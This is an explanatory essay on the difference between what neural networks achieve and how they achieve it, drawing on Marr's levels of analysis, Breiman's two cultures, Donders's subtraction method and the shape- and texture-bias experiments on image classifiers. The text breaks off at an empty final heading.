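# What neural networks achieve and how they achieve it: task performance and mechanism in deep learning

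## What a network computes and how it computes it

A neural network is a computer program that turns one set of numbers into another through many small operations. Its settings come from examples, whereas an ordinary program follows rules written by hand. A network may take in the pixels of a photograph and output a name for the object in it, or take in a passage of text and output a guess at the next word. Image classifiers, translation systems and chat assistants such as ChatGPT all work this way. A network's task performance is how well its outputs meet a stated measure, such as the share of photographs it labels correctly. Its mechanism is the internal parts and steps that cause those outputs. Networks with many different mechanisms can score highly because of how engineers train them.

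### Training on outputs

Neural networks are built from units. *Deep Learning for Cognitive Neuroscience* (Storrs and Kriegeskorte, 2019) describes a unit as taking in several numbers, multiplying each by a weight, adding up the products and passing the sum through a simple nonlinear function. The result is the unit's activation. Units are arranged in layers that feed one another, and a network counts as deep when it has more than one layer between input and output. Everything the network has learned is in its weights, and a large language model has billions of them.

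The weights start as small random numbers, so the first outputs are worthless. To improve them, engineers need examples with known answers, called targets, and a loss, which is a single number for how far the outputs fall from the targets. A common choice is the average squared error:

$$L(w) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(f_w(x_i) - y_i\right)^2$$

Here $x_i$ is the $i$-th of $N$ training inputs, $y_i$ is its target, and $f_w(x_i)$ is the network's output with weights $w$. Backpropagation computes the derivative of the loss with respect to each weight, which is how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Gradient descent then changes each weight by a small step opposite in sign to its derivative, $w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\partial L/\partial w$, where $\eta$ sets the step size.

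Gradient descent can be illustrated with a unit that multiplies its input by a single weight, $w = 0.5$. If the input is 2 and the target is 3, the output is 1 and the squared-error loss is 4. The derivative of the loss with respect to $w$ is $2 \times (1 - 3) \times 2 = -8$, so one step with learning rate $\eta = 0.05$ raises the weight to 0.9. The output rises to 1.8 and the loss falls to 1.44. Training a real network means repeating this for all the weights over a very large number of examples.

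Language models start with the same procedure. The target is the next token (a word or piece of a word) in real text, and the loss grows as the model gives that token a lower probability. After this "pre-training", according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, developers train the model further on chosen examples and use reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones.

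A network can fit its training examples closely and still do badly on new ones. Researchers therefore measure performance on a held-out test set, which contains examples of the same kind that play no part in training. A benchmark is a fixed public test, and *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes the procedure as splitting the data, allowing anything on the training part, and ranking models on the test part.

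In the formula above, the weights affect the loss only through the outputs, $f_w(x_i)$. Two networks whose outputs agree on every training example therefore have the same loss, however they compute those outputs. If they also agree on the test examples, they have the same test score. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* that knowing a model's objective is next-token prediction tells us little about how the model meets it.

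Which mechanism a training run produces depends on the learner's inductive bias, its tendency to extend limited data in one way rather than another. Some of this bias comes from the architecture. Networks for images often reuse one set of weights at every position in the picture, which Storrs and Kriegeskorte describe as a prior belief that the same feature, such as a vertical edge or a bird's wing, may appear anywhere. The optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights, also contributes, because gradient descent can only reach solutions that small downhill steps lead to from the random starting weights. Many engineers also add a penalty on large weights to the loss, which makes the loss depend on the inside of the network, but only on the size of the weights. These biases don't necessarily single out one mechanism. Researchers speak of underspecification when many models fit the training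 data and achieve the same test score but behave differently elsewhere.

### Adding the numbers from 1 to 100

For example, two methods of adding the whole numbers from 1 to 100 both give 5,050. One is a loop that starts a running total at zero and adds each number in turn. The other is the formula $n(n+1)/2$, which comes from pairing numbers from opposite ends of the list. Pairing 1 + 100, 2 + 99, 3 + 98 and so on makes fifty pairs that each sum to 101, and 50 × 101 is 5,050.

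The input-output function pairs each input with its output: 1 gives 1, 2 gives 3, 3 gives 6, 100 gives 5,050, and so on. The loop and the formula compute the same function for positive whole numbers, but they are different algorithms, or step-by-step procedures for computing a function, and the difference has measurable consequences.

The loop and the formula differ most obviously in running time. For $n$ = 1,000,000, the loop performs a million additions, while the formula still needs one addition, one multiplication and one halving. The effects of damage are more informative. If the loop skips one addition for $n$ = 100, say the 37, the answer is 5,013. Skipping any one addition lowers the answer by at most 100, about 2% of the total. If the formula loses its halving step, the answer is 10,100, twice the correct total, and if it loses the "+1", the answer is 5,000. Someone who saw only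 the wrong answer 5,013 would have good reason to suspect a loop.

The loop and the formula also differ on inputs of a kind that the task never included. Given −3, the loop adds nothing and returns 0, whereas the formula returns (−3 × −2)/2, which is 3. Inputs that differ in kind from the training data are called out-of-distribution. They matter because two methods that give the same answers on every ordinary input can still give different answers on these.

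A program could also look up the answers in a stored table of the first hundred. It would compute nothing, and it would be correct from 1 to 100 but have no answer for 101. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that held whole conversations from such a table, and Beckmann and Queloz observe that sceptics in effect treat language models as real-world approximations of it. Both think that findings from inside the models make this view hard to defend. But the loop, the formula and the table would all get full marks on a test set drawn from the numbers 1 to 100.

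A pocket calculator and a child with a pencil could both run the loop, using the same algorithm but different mechanisms. A mechanism is the process by which the parts of a particular device produce its output, step by step. The algorithm describes that process in outline, leaving out physical details such as the pencil or the transistors.

### Two networks that draw one skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two small networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes the position of one pixel as input and outputs its colour. Running a network over all the pixels produces an image that shows its entire input-output function, which nobody could do for a language model.

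One of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. A visitor picked favourites from 15 images, and an evolutionary algorithm then altered the networks behind them by changing weights and adding units and connections. Visitors chose whatever looked interesting, often without a particular picture in mind. To make the other network, the researchers rewrote the evolved one in standard layers, which left its computation unchanged. They then replaced its weights with random ones and used gradient descent to train it to reproduce the skull. The two networks produce effectively identical pictures.

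In this setting, the activations of each hidden unit (a unit between input and output) also form a picture, so the researchers could inspect every step. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate units correspond to the overall shape, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. The gradient-trained network shows an irregular patchwork through all twelve layers below the output and becomes symmetric only at the end. When the researchers varied single weights in the evolved network, one opened and closed the mouth and another made the skull wink. In the gradient-trained network, changing a weight only smeared the picture, without producing any meaningful change.

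Kumar and colleagues' basic result looks sound. Two networks with the same architecture and the same outputs can differ greatly inside, depending on how their weights were found. The researchers chose which weight changes to display, but they tried to show both networks at their best and published the full set. They also considered whether the patchwork appeared only because they were looking at units one at a time, and found the same disorder when they moved many weights together in random directions. Their larger suggestion, that big models trained by gradient descent are disordered in the same way, is much more speculative. They support it partly with an example from GPT-3, a language model from 2020, which correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers but gave 10 as the total of 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, in three trials of each.

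A follow-up, *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026), replaced Picbreeder's human visitors with a vision-language model, which handles both pictures and text. The skull network it examined was far less disordered inside than the gradient-trained one, but it did not divide neatly into features such as an opening mouth. This result comes from a single skull, but it fits the idea that the search affects the mechanism even when the effect isn't visible in the picture.

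### Marr's three levels

The standard vocabulary for describing what a network computes and how it computes it is older than deep learning. The neuroscientist David Marr (1982) proposed that fully understanding an information-processing device requires understanding it at three levels, which he explained using a supermarket cash register.

The computational level concerns what the device computes and why. A cash register adds rather than multiplies because of what shoppers expect of a bill: buying nothing costs nothing, neither the order of the goods nor splitting them into two piles changes the total, and a refund cancels a purchase. Together, these conditions define addition. The algorithmic level covers how the register represents numbers and what procedure it uses to add them. With ordinary numerals, the procedure can be the school method of adding the last digits first and carrying.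 Roman numerals would make addition much harder. The implementation level is the physical device. To show how little an algorithm depends on the device, Marr gives the example of a machine built from a wooden construction toy that ran a standard, unbeatable procedure for tic-tac-toe.

Performance belongs at Marr's computational level, where he describes a device's "performance" as a mapping from one kind of information to another. A test score only measures how often the outputs match the targets on a sample of inputs, and it leaves out the "why" of the computational level. Mechanism covers the two lower levels, the algorithm and the parts that carry it out. Marr (1976), in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, instead had four levels, with "mechanisms" as a separate level between algorithm and hardware.

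Networks don't fit the scheme as neatly as cash registers do. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) puts the training objective at the computational level, which is reasonable because people wrote the objective and know exactly what it is. The algorithmic level is harder to apply. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (Davies and Khakzar, 2024) points out that earlier work applied the levels to the learning process, so that "the algorithm" meant the training procedure. One can always describe the trained network's own algorithm as the whole sequence of multiplications and additions from input to output, but this description, though true, explains almost nothing. A useful one would say what the activations stand for and what the operations do with them, which somebody has to discover. Ku and colleagues add that networks blur the line between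 algorithm and implementation. An engineer can write down a cash register's procedure without mentioning its gears, but a trained network's weights are both its working parts and the only record of its procedure.

### Evidence from outside and from inside

Researchers can study a mechanism without looking inside the system, by running behavioural experiments. They choose inputs for which rival accounts predict different outputs or errors, and the results can show which proposed algorithm fits. Marr noted that algorithms tend to fail in very different ways when pushed to their limits or deprived of information. He and Tomaso Poggio had devised an algorithm for matching the images from two eyes, but they concluded from experiments on human perception that the brain does not use it. They replaced the algorithm and kept the computational theory.

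Ku and colleagues describe a similar test of GPT-4, a language model from 2023. Asked to count the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when the answer was 29. Counting the letters one by one should not produce such a gap. But 30 is presumably more common than 29 in written text, so a system trained to predict text could well be biased towards it. An average score over all list lengths would have hidden this difference. For the same reason, Storrs and Kriegeskorte treat a model's success at a task that people do well as weak evidence that it works as people do, and ask whether it makes the same mistakes on the same items. There are also formal limits on what even careful experiments of this kind can establish about mechanism.

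The other evidence comes from inside the network, which is far easier to study than a brain. Researchers can stop a network, restart it, record every activation, and remove any part and put it back. To find out what information the activations carry, they often train a small extra classifier, called a probe, to predict some property from them, such as whether a word is a noun. But a probe may rely on information that the network never uses, and Davies and Khakzar warn that a powerful enough probe can memorise the answers.

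Researchers can find out whether a network uses a pattern they have recorded by intervening, which means deliberately changing an activation to see whether the output changes. Beckmann and Queloz describe a case in which researchers recorded a pattern of activation in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and in photographs. When the researchers held the pattern at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model replied that it was the bridge. This shows that the pattern can drive the output. But ten times the maximum is far from ordinary operation, and smaller changes would give better evidence of what the pattern normally does. For many leading models, only the developer can run such tests because the weights are not public, and everyone else has to rely on the model's behaviour.

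## Why machine learning rewards results and cognitive psychology looks for mechanism

Cognitive psychologists study a mind that nobody can stop, copy or take apart, so, like machine-learning researchers, they give a system inputs and record its outputs. But machine-learning researchers usually want to know how good the outputs are, whereas cognitive psychologists want to know what process produced them. This difference comes mostly from the problems the two fields set out to solve.

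### Breiman's two cultures

The best-known defence of judging by results came from a statistician. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, described two cultures among people who analyse data. Both picture nature as a black box that turns inputs, such as today's weather readings, into a response, such as tomorrow's ozone level. Statisticians in the "data modeling" culture assume a form for the inside of the box, often a linear regression:

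$$y = b_0 + \sum_{m=1}^{M} b_m x_m + \varepsilon$$

Here $y$ is the response, the $x_m$ are $M$ inputs and $\varepsilon$ is random noise. The statistician estimates the coefficients $b_m$ from data and interprets them as facts about how nature works. Researchers in the "algorithmic modeling" culture treat the process that produces $y$ from the inputs as unknown. They look for any function $f(x)$ that predicts $y$ accurately on held-out data.

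Breiman put 98% of statisticians in the first culture and 2% in the second, predictive culture, which he said also included many people in other fields. He did not base these figures on a survey, and Brad Efron, a Stanford statistician who replied to him in the same journal, thought the predictive culture around Stanford was a lot bigger than 2%.

Breiman's views came from thirteen years as a freelance consultant. In one project, the US Environmental Protection Agency wanted to know whether a compound contained chlorine, given its mass spectrum, which records the weights of the fragments a molecule breaks into. Trained chemists could work this out, but they were too few and too expensive. Breiman built a decision tree, a program that sorts cases by a series of yes-no questions, using a set of 1,500 questions about spectra. He had 30,000 compounds of known structure and set aside 5,000 for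 testing. The tree was right 95% of the time, both for compounds with chlorine and for those without. When he described the method to a friend, a prominent statistician at Berkeley, the friend first asked, "What's the model for the data?"

Breiman also argued against inferring how nature works from a model just because it fits the data. Suppose a statistician has 30 possible inputs and wants the best regression that uses five of them. There are about 140,000 ways to choose the five, and many of the resulting equations will have errors within 1% of the lowest but lead to different conclusions about which inputs are important. Breiman found the same problem with neural networks when he trained one small network 100 times on the same data, with new random starting weights each time, and got 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error. He called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in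 which four witnesses give different accounts of one incident. It is an early example of what researchers now call underspecification.

The Rashomon effect is as much a problem for Breiman's side as for his opponents. If 32 solutions score about the same, choosing a network by its score does not show how it works. Breiman accepted this, and advised aiming for predictive accuracy first and trying to understand the reasons afterwards.

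### What shared tests reward

Predictive accuracy has a practical advantage over insight because strangers can compare it. In 1992 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology set up a competition for programs that read handwritten digits, with 223,000 images from more than 2,000 writers. One method, which Yali Amit and Donald Geman built from more than 1,000 small decision trees, got 0.7% of 50,000 test digits wrong. Breiman put this close to the limit of human error. Rival researchers can compare their own error rates with 0.7% without having a view on the theory behind the trees.

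ImageNet did the same for recognising objects in photographs. It is a large collection of labelled pictures, and its yearly contest ranked programs by top-5 error, the share of pictures for which the right label is not among the program's five best guesses. In *Artificial cognition*, Taylor and Taylor (2020) describe a deep network's success in the 2012 contest as a watershed for deep learning. The result counted without an explanation of how the network told one object from another.

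Scores can be misleading. Efron warned that new methods always seem to beat old ones, partly because their inventors choose favourable examples and put more effort into tuning the new method than the old one. A shared test set prevents inventors from choosing the examples, but it doesn't prevent unequal tuning, and it can have faults that let a program score well for the wrong reasons.

Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021), in *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, studied the 100 most highly cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, for the years 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They read the abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion of each paper line by line, more than 3,500 sentences in all, and marked every property presented as desirable. Performance appeared in 96% of the papers, generalisation in 89%, building on past work in 88%,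 quantitative evidence in 85%, efficiency in 84% and novelty in 77%. Only 32% of the papers mentioned a need in society that the work might serve, and 2% mentioned a possible harm.

These percentages are good evidence of what authors expected to impress reviewers, but weaker evidence of what they cared about, because authors can praise both accuracy and understanding in the same paper and the count doesn't measure how much either mattered to them. Deciding which values a sentence expresses also takes judgement. Pairs of annotators agreed 87% of the time, but their agreement on the values in each paper was only moderate after correcting for chance. The figures don't cover papers written after 2019, and they don't describe ordinary conference papers because Birhane and colleagues deliberately chose famous ones.

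### Why putting results first made sense

People who pay for a prediction often have no use for the reasons behind it. Efron's example was the post office, which is happy with any method that reads addresses correctly. The statistician David Cox, who also replied to Breiman, disagreed with the article's main argument but conceded that a purely empirical black box is sometimes the better choice, as in short-term economic forecasting and real-time flood forecasting. Bruce Hoadley, who worked for the credit-scoring company Fair, Isaac, reported that its engineers had been working profitably in Breiman's second culture since the 1960s.

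Commercial interest in machine learning has grown since then. In Birhane and colleagues' sample, the share of papers with a corporate author rose from 24% in 2008–09 to 55% in 2018–19. This may have strengthened the emphasis on performance, but we can't tell from these figures alone. Some customers, however, want models they can interpret. Breiman's friends in biostatistics told him that doctors could interpret a logistic regression, which combines weighted inputs into a probability, but not a vote among fifty decision trees. They said doctors would choose interpretability over accuracy.

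The historical case for judging by results is that researchers who started from a theory of mechanism kept losing to those who didn't. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), a short essay by a leading researcher in reinforcement learning, gives examples from four fields. In chess, most researchers tried to build in human understanding of the game, but the program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search through possible moves. Some of the researchers who lost objected that people don't play chess that way. The same thing happened in Go twenty years later, when a program succeeded by combining search with learning from games it played against itself.

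In the 1970s, the US defence research agency DARPA sponsored a speech recognition competition. Programs that contained expert knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract lost to statistical methods that used less knowledge of speech and far more computation. Computer vision began with hand-designed methods for finding edges and simple solid shapes, but deep networks have since replaced those methods.

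Sutton's explanation is that computation keeps getting cheaper. Building in knowledge helps at first and is satisfying, but the gains level off, and the added complexity makes it harder to use methods that benefit from more computing power. A researcher who accepts this argument will work on search and learning rather than on theories of how people see or speak.

Sutton picked these examples as prominent cases of the lesson, so they don't show how often built-in knowledge has helped. Vision is a mixed case even by his own account, since modern networks keep convolution, the sharing of weights across the picture, which people built in. His argument is advice about what to build, so someone could accept all of it and still want to know how the winning system works. Sutton goes further when he calls the contents of minds "tremendously, irredeemably complex" and tells researchers to stop looking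 for simple ways to think about them. If trained networks are like that too, short and accurate accounts of their mechanisms may not exist, and researchers can find out by trying to produce such accounts for one network at a time.

### Donders and the timing of thought

People can already recognise faces and understand sentences, so a psychologist achieves little by showing that they can. In *A neural network walks into a lab*, Ma and Peters (2020) write that machine learning researchers often treat human performance as just a benchmark for deep networks to beat. Cognitive scientists treat a network that reaches the human level as a starting point, and are interested in whether it reproduces the detail of human behaviour as the task changes.

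In 1868 the Dutch physiologist Franciscus Donders found a way to study steps of thought that nobody could observe. He compared response times in tasks that differed, he believed, by a single mental stage. The following times are invented, but they show how his subtraction works:

| Task | Stages needed | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Press a button when any lamp lights | detect, press | 200 ms |
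| Press only if the lamp is red, and ignore green | detect, tell the colours apart, press | 270 ms |
| Press the left button for red and the right for green | detect, tell the colours apart, choose a button, press | 350 ms |

Subtracting the first time from the second gives 70 milliseconds for telling the colours apart, and subtracting the second from the third gives 80 milliseconds for choosing a button. Accuracy scores would not reveal these differences, because almost everybody would get almost every trial right in all three tasks.

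The subtraction assumes that adding a stage leaves the other stages unchanged. But people might be less ready to press in the second task because they may not have to. If this slows the press by 20 milliseconds, telling the colours apart takes only 50 milliseconds, not 70. A psychologist can test the assumption by replacing the green lamp with an orange one, which makes the colours harder to tell apart. If the stages are separate, the second and third tasks should slow down by the same amount and the first should not change. If the first task also slows down, something is wrong with the account.

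Behaviourists, who dominated psychology for part of the twentieth century, ruled out such hidden stages. They held that mental processes were not a proper subject for science and studied only stimulus and response, which amounts to describing an input-output function. Taylor and Taylor date the break to the 1950s, when early cognitive psychologists objected, and cite the linguist Noam Chomsky as one of those who made it respectable to invoke mental constructs again. A cognitive psychologist could now say that a driver braked late because her attention was divided. Attention, like Donders's stages, can't be observed directly, but the explanation predicts that a second task will slow braking even when the road and the hazard stay the same, and an experiment can show that prediction to be wrong.

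Psychologists have to infer the process because the mind has no design document. They also need to understand it to predict behaviour in situations nobody has tested. Cox made this point about statistics in general. Forecasting works well without any theory when the future resembles the data. But people also ask questions on which there are no direct past data, such as how an epidemic of the human form of mad cow disease will develop, or what would happen to cancer rates if doctors cut their use of X-rays by a tenth. Cox thought that such predictions become increasingly tentative without some understanding of the underlying process.

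Engineers face the same problem when a network meets conditions its training didn't include. Ma and Peters mention networks that played Atari video games at or above human level but failed badly when objects on the screen were moved a few pixels from their positions in training. Engineers couldn't have seen this weakness in the game scores, and they are not much better than psychologists at predicting such failures from a network's design. Taylor and Taylor estimate that some image classifiers have so many parameters that a person couldn't read through a list of them in fifty years.

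### Benchmarks and experiments

Taylor and Taylor conclude that psychologists should study networks the way they study people. They call benchmarks indispensable to engineers who want the best product, but they object to the inference "If I can build it to be better, I understand it", which they say they have seen researchers draw.

Suppose a team adds a part to a network, calls it a memory, and sees the test score rise from 80% to 84%. The team concludes that the network needed to remember earlier inputs. But the new part also added weights, and the team may have trained the new network for longer or tuned it more carefully. A network with the same number of extra weights and no memory might have reached 84% too. The improvement is real, and it is enough for somebody who only wants a better product, but it doesn't favour the team's explanation over the others, because any of them would account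 for it. The physicist Richard Feynman remarked that he did not understand what he could not create, and Taylor and Taylor allow that being able to build a thing might be necessary for understanding it, even though it isn't sufficient.

The word "experiment" adds to the confusion. Machine-learning researchers sometimes use it for running a model on a task to see how well it does, or whether it beats the best existing score. Cognitive psychologists use it for an attempt to prove an explanation wrong while holding everything constant except the factor being tested.

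PilotNet is a neural network that takes images of the road ahead and outputs a steering angle. Engineers at the chip company NVIDIA found that activations in its higher layers correlated with image features that looked to them like contours on the ground. The correlation didn't show that the contours controlled the steering, so the engineers made three altered versions of the images. They shifted only the pixels that their method had picked out, only the other pixels, or the whole image. Shifting the selected pixels changed the steering about as much as shifting the whole image, while shifting the other pixels changed it very little. The experiment shows which part of the image PilotNet uses to steer, but not how the network turns contours into an angle.

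Taylor and Taylor set out a sequence for such research, with examples at each step. The first step is to document a behaviour that is real and not random. Robert Geirhos and colleagues, for example, found that three well-known image classifiers lost accuracy much faster than people did as visual noise increased. The networks had seen only clean photographs, but training on one kind of distortion protected them against that kind alone, which suggests that the clean training pictures don't fully explain the problem.

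Researchers next infer the cause from an experiment like the one on PilotNet, or like those that put an object's shape and texture in conflict to see which a network relies on. They then look for the conditions in which the behaviour stops. One group tested five face-recognition programs on pictures that they gradually blurred or degraded in other ways. A deep network did best in most conditions, but over a wide range an older program with hand-designed features beat several of the other deep networks. The group had expected deep networks to do better throughout.

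The last step is to change the machine and predict what will happen, which Taylor and Taylor regard as the highest level of explanation. Psychologists can rarely do this with people. Margaret Henderson and John Serences studied why image networks represent horizontal and vertical edges more finely than slanted ones. They suspected the training photographs were the cause, so they retrained a network on rotated versions. The preference rotated by the same amount. It's hard to think of another explanation that would have predicted this. The result settles where the preference comes from, but shows less about how the network computes with it.

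Changing the machine can also improve its performance. Researchers at the AI company DeepMind found that UNREAL, an agent that learns by trial and error in simulated scenes, had worse visual acuity than people. They guessed that it would learn about large objects more readily than small ones. They confirmed this with a task in which the agent had to point to the left of two objects, which it learned more slowly when the other one was large. They then gave the agent an input filter modelled on the fovea, the part of the human eye with the sharpest vision, and it performed better.

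Taylor and Taylor have also applied Donders's method to MSDNet, an image classifier with several exits that let it answer early when a picture is easy. Its response times fell into five clear plateaus, from which they inferred that it had exactly five intermediate classifiers. This shows that timing can reveal structure, but they had trained the network themselves and already knew the answer. The method also works only on networks whose processing time varies. A standard image classifier performs the same number of operations for every picture, so its response times don't reveal its structure.

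Psychology's methods have to be adapted for neural networks. Psychologists test a few dozen people and generalise to everyone else, on the assumption that human minds are built alike. Networks have many different architectures, and we can learn little about one architecture from an experiment on another. But most trained networks always give the same response to the same input, so experimenters need far fewer repeated trials.

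This programme could be criticised as a return to behaviourism, since it works from inputs and outputs. Taylor and Taylor reply that cognitive psychologists have used the same methods to identify mechanisms of attention and memory, and that there is no reason for the methods to fail on machines. The strength of this reply depends on psychology's own record, which some psychologists consider poor.

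### Exceptions in both fields

In *Choosing Prediction Over Explanation in Psychology* (2017), Tal Yarkoni and Jacob Westfall argued that psychology's focus on explaining behaviour had produced intricate theories that predicted it poorly. They urged psychologists to borrow from machine learning and put prediction first. A theory adjusted to fit sixty people may not fit anyone else, and a held-out test set would quickly show this.

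Iris van Rooij and Olivia Guest, in *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence* (2025), also find psychology's theories weak, but they draw nearly the opposite conclusion. In their view, psychologists have collected experimental effects without enough formal theory to make sense of them, and artificial intelligence researchers tend to mistake their products for theories of the mind. More accurate prediction would address Yarkoni and Westfall's complaint but not van Rooij and Guest's. Psychology has a long practice of testing one proposed process against another, but it does not already have the explanations that machine learning lacks.

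Ma and Peters describe cognitive psychology's usual model of a mental process as an assembly of simple parts with fewer than 20 adjustable numbers, often working on a few features that the researcher chose by hand. The hypothesis behind such a model is clear, but the model may not scale up to anything as complicated as a natural scene, a weakness that Sutton would recognise. Deep networks can handle natural scenes, and training them sometimes produces solutions that no researcher had imagined. But a psychologist who uses a deep network to model the mind may be replacing one black box with another.

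Some machine-learning researchers also look for mechanism. Many of the experiments that Taylor and Taylor hold up as models came from machine-learning researchers, who were publishing such work at the field's main conferences. Breiman also wanted more than prediction. He analysed the records of 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom had died, with 19 measurements for each. Guessing that everyone survived would be wrong 20.6% of the time. A logistic regression was wrong 17.4% of the time, and a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, was wrong 12.3% of the time. Measurements 7 and 11 appeared important in the regression, but 12 and 17 did in the forest. When Breiman ran the regression with measurement 12 alone, its error rate fell to 15.7%, so the forest seems to have revealed a useful measurement that the original regression had not.

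Breiman concluded that a model which predicts better also gives more reliable information about the underlying mechanism. This is plausible when the rival model barely beats a guess, but here the two methods differed by about eight patients in 155. Measurements 12 and 17 were also so closely correlated that the data couldn't show which was important, let alone whether either caused a death. The mechanism Breiman wanted to learn about was that of the disease. He gave random forests an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability, and the forest could be useful to medicine without anyone understanding how its trees reached their vote. A researcher who wants to explain a trained network, however, is asking how the model itself works.

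Later statisticians have softened the division. Kass (2021), in *The Two Cultures*, recalls how much the gap between statisticians and computer scientists bothered Breiman in the 1990s. *Reflections on Breiman's Two Cultures of Statistical Modeling* agrees with Breiman that open-ended predictive methods are valuable but disagrees with his dismissal of Bayesian statistics, which combines data with prior assumptions. It treats Bayesian inference as a form of prediction in which the prior keeps the model from fitting the data too closely.

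Paper abstracts also give some evidence of how attitudes have changed. In *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields*, Jiang, August and colleagues (2025) extended the count by Birhane and colleagues to 226,600 abstracts published between 2013 and 2022. They used word lists to detect ten values, one of which covers both understanding a phenomenon and grounding work in theory. Computer-vision abstracts stressed performance, generalisability and novelty. In fields that join computing to another subject, such as computational biology, mentions of both understanding and performance rose over the decade.

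If the two values were rivals, we would expect the first to rise at the expense of the second. Word lists are a crude measure, though, and Jiang and colleagues note that authors often imply a value without naming it. Authors also use abstracts to advertise their work, so a rise in talk of understanding could partly reflect a change in how they promote it. The data end in 2022, before most of the recent work on how large language models function internally.

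## Identically trained networks with equal scores and different strategies

Breiman trained one small network 100 times and got 32 solutions with about the same test error. But networks with different weights can still compute the same function, so his result doesn't show how much the choice among them matters. To find out, researchers have to test equally accurate networks on inputs the usual test leaves out. A group at DeepMind did this for image classifiers in 2017, using an experiment that psychologists had designed for small children.

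### Shape against colour

The philosopher W.V.O. Quine imagined a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The word could mean rabbit, animal, white thing or that particular rabbit, and one example isn't enough to tell which. Yet children often guess a new word correctly from one example. Developmental psychologists attribute this to biases that rule out most of the candidate meanings. One is the shape bias, the tendency of children from about the age of two to extend a new noun to objects of the same shape rather than the same colour, size or texture.

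Ritter, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks*, looked for this bias in Inception, then one of the most accurate networks on ImageNet. Each item in their test is a set of three pictures. In one triple, the probe is a silver tuning fork, the shape match is a black tuning fork, and the colour match is a silver capo, the clamp that guitarists put on the neck of the instrument. The two matches each get a new label, and the network has to give one of these labels to the probe. Inception has no outputs for new labels, so the researchers recorded its activations just before the output layer for all three pictures. They gave the probe the label of whichever match had the more similar activations. The shape bias is then

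$$B_s = \frac{\text{number of probes that get the shape match's label}}{\text{number of probes}}$$

A value of 0.5 means no preference between shape and colour, and 1 means shape every time.

The psychologist Linda Smith supplied photographs of objects from psychology experiments on shape bias. They showed ten triples, each on five backgrounds, for a total of 50 probes. The researchers found another 30 triples, including the tuning forks, through web image searches. Inception scored 0.68 on Smith's photographs (34 of 50 probes) and 0.97 on the web images.

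Ritter and colleagues then trained 15 Inception networks that differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the random parts of training, such as the starting weights. All 15 reached nearly identical accuracy on ImageNet. Their shape bias averaged 0.628 (standard deviation 0.049) on Smith's pictures and 0.958 (standard deviation 0.037) on the web pictures. The correlation between shape bias and accuracy was 0.15 on Smith's pictures and −0.06 on the web pictures, and neither correlation was statistically significant.

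Ritter and colleagues concluded that otherwise identical networks arrive at "qualitatively different solutions". That is a lot to rest on these numbers.

A standard deviation of 0.049 is about two and a half triples out of 50, and a network two standard deviations below the average would still have preferred shape. On so small a set, networks with the same overall preference could differ this much by deciding a few close cases differently. The correlations are also weak evidence, because with only 15 networks a correlation had to reach about 0.44 to count as significant, so the study could have missed a moderate link. It does show that networks with nearly equal accuracy varied somewhat in how they treated these pictures.

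Ritter and colleagues also warn that behavioural tools often give no insight into the internal mechanism, and they did not find out how the weights and the pixels together produce a preference for shape. They suggested removing units from the network as a next step. Knowing about the preference is still useful. Someone building a fruit classifier on top of Inception, for example, should be careful, because colour often matters more than shape in telling fruit apart. In a post for general readers, *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks using Cognitive Psychology*, Barrett and Ritter (2017) added that researchers need a large sample of trained networks, just as psychologists don't draw conclusions from a single subject.

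### Cat shapes with elephant skin

The triples compared shape only with colour, although the same post claimed that the networks preferred shape to "colour or texture". Texture turned out to compete with shape much more strongly than colour did.

For *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made 1,280 pictures in which shape and texture conflict, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface pattern of another. Ten people, told that there was no right or wrong answer, saw each picture for a fraction of a second and picked one of 16 categories. Four convolutional networks (CNNs) classified the same pictures. All four had correctly classified the original object and texture images, so if a network didn't answer "cat", it wasn't simply because it couldn't recognise one.

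Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9% of people's answers matched the shape, compared with 42.9% of AlexNet's, 31.2% of GoogLeNet's, 22.1% of ResNet-50's and 17.2% of VGG-16's. ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network, gave the elephant-skinned cat a 63.9% probability of being an Indian elephant.

This is consistent with the earlier result, because a network can favour texture over shape and shape over colour. Shape bias is always relative to another cue, so a single figure for it means little unless that cue is named.

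Geirhos and colleagues traced the preference for texture to the training pictures. Small patches of an ImageNet photograph carry a lot of information about the object. A network given only patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the right label among its five best guesses 70% of the time. The researchers then repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer helped identify the object. On these pictures the patch network scored only 10%. A ResNet-50 trained on them gave the shape answer in 81% of cases, compared with 22% for the same architecture trained on ordinary photographs. Another ResNet-50, trained on both kinds of picture and then on ordinary photographs alone, got 76.7% of ImageNet right on its first guess, against 76.1% for the standard version.

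### Is it texture?

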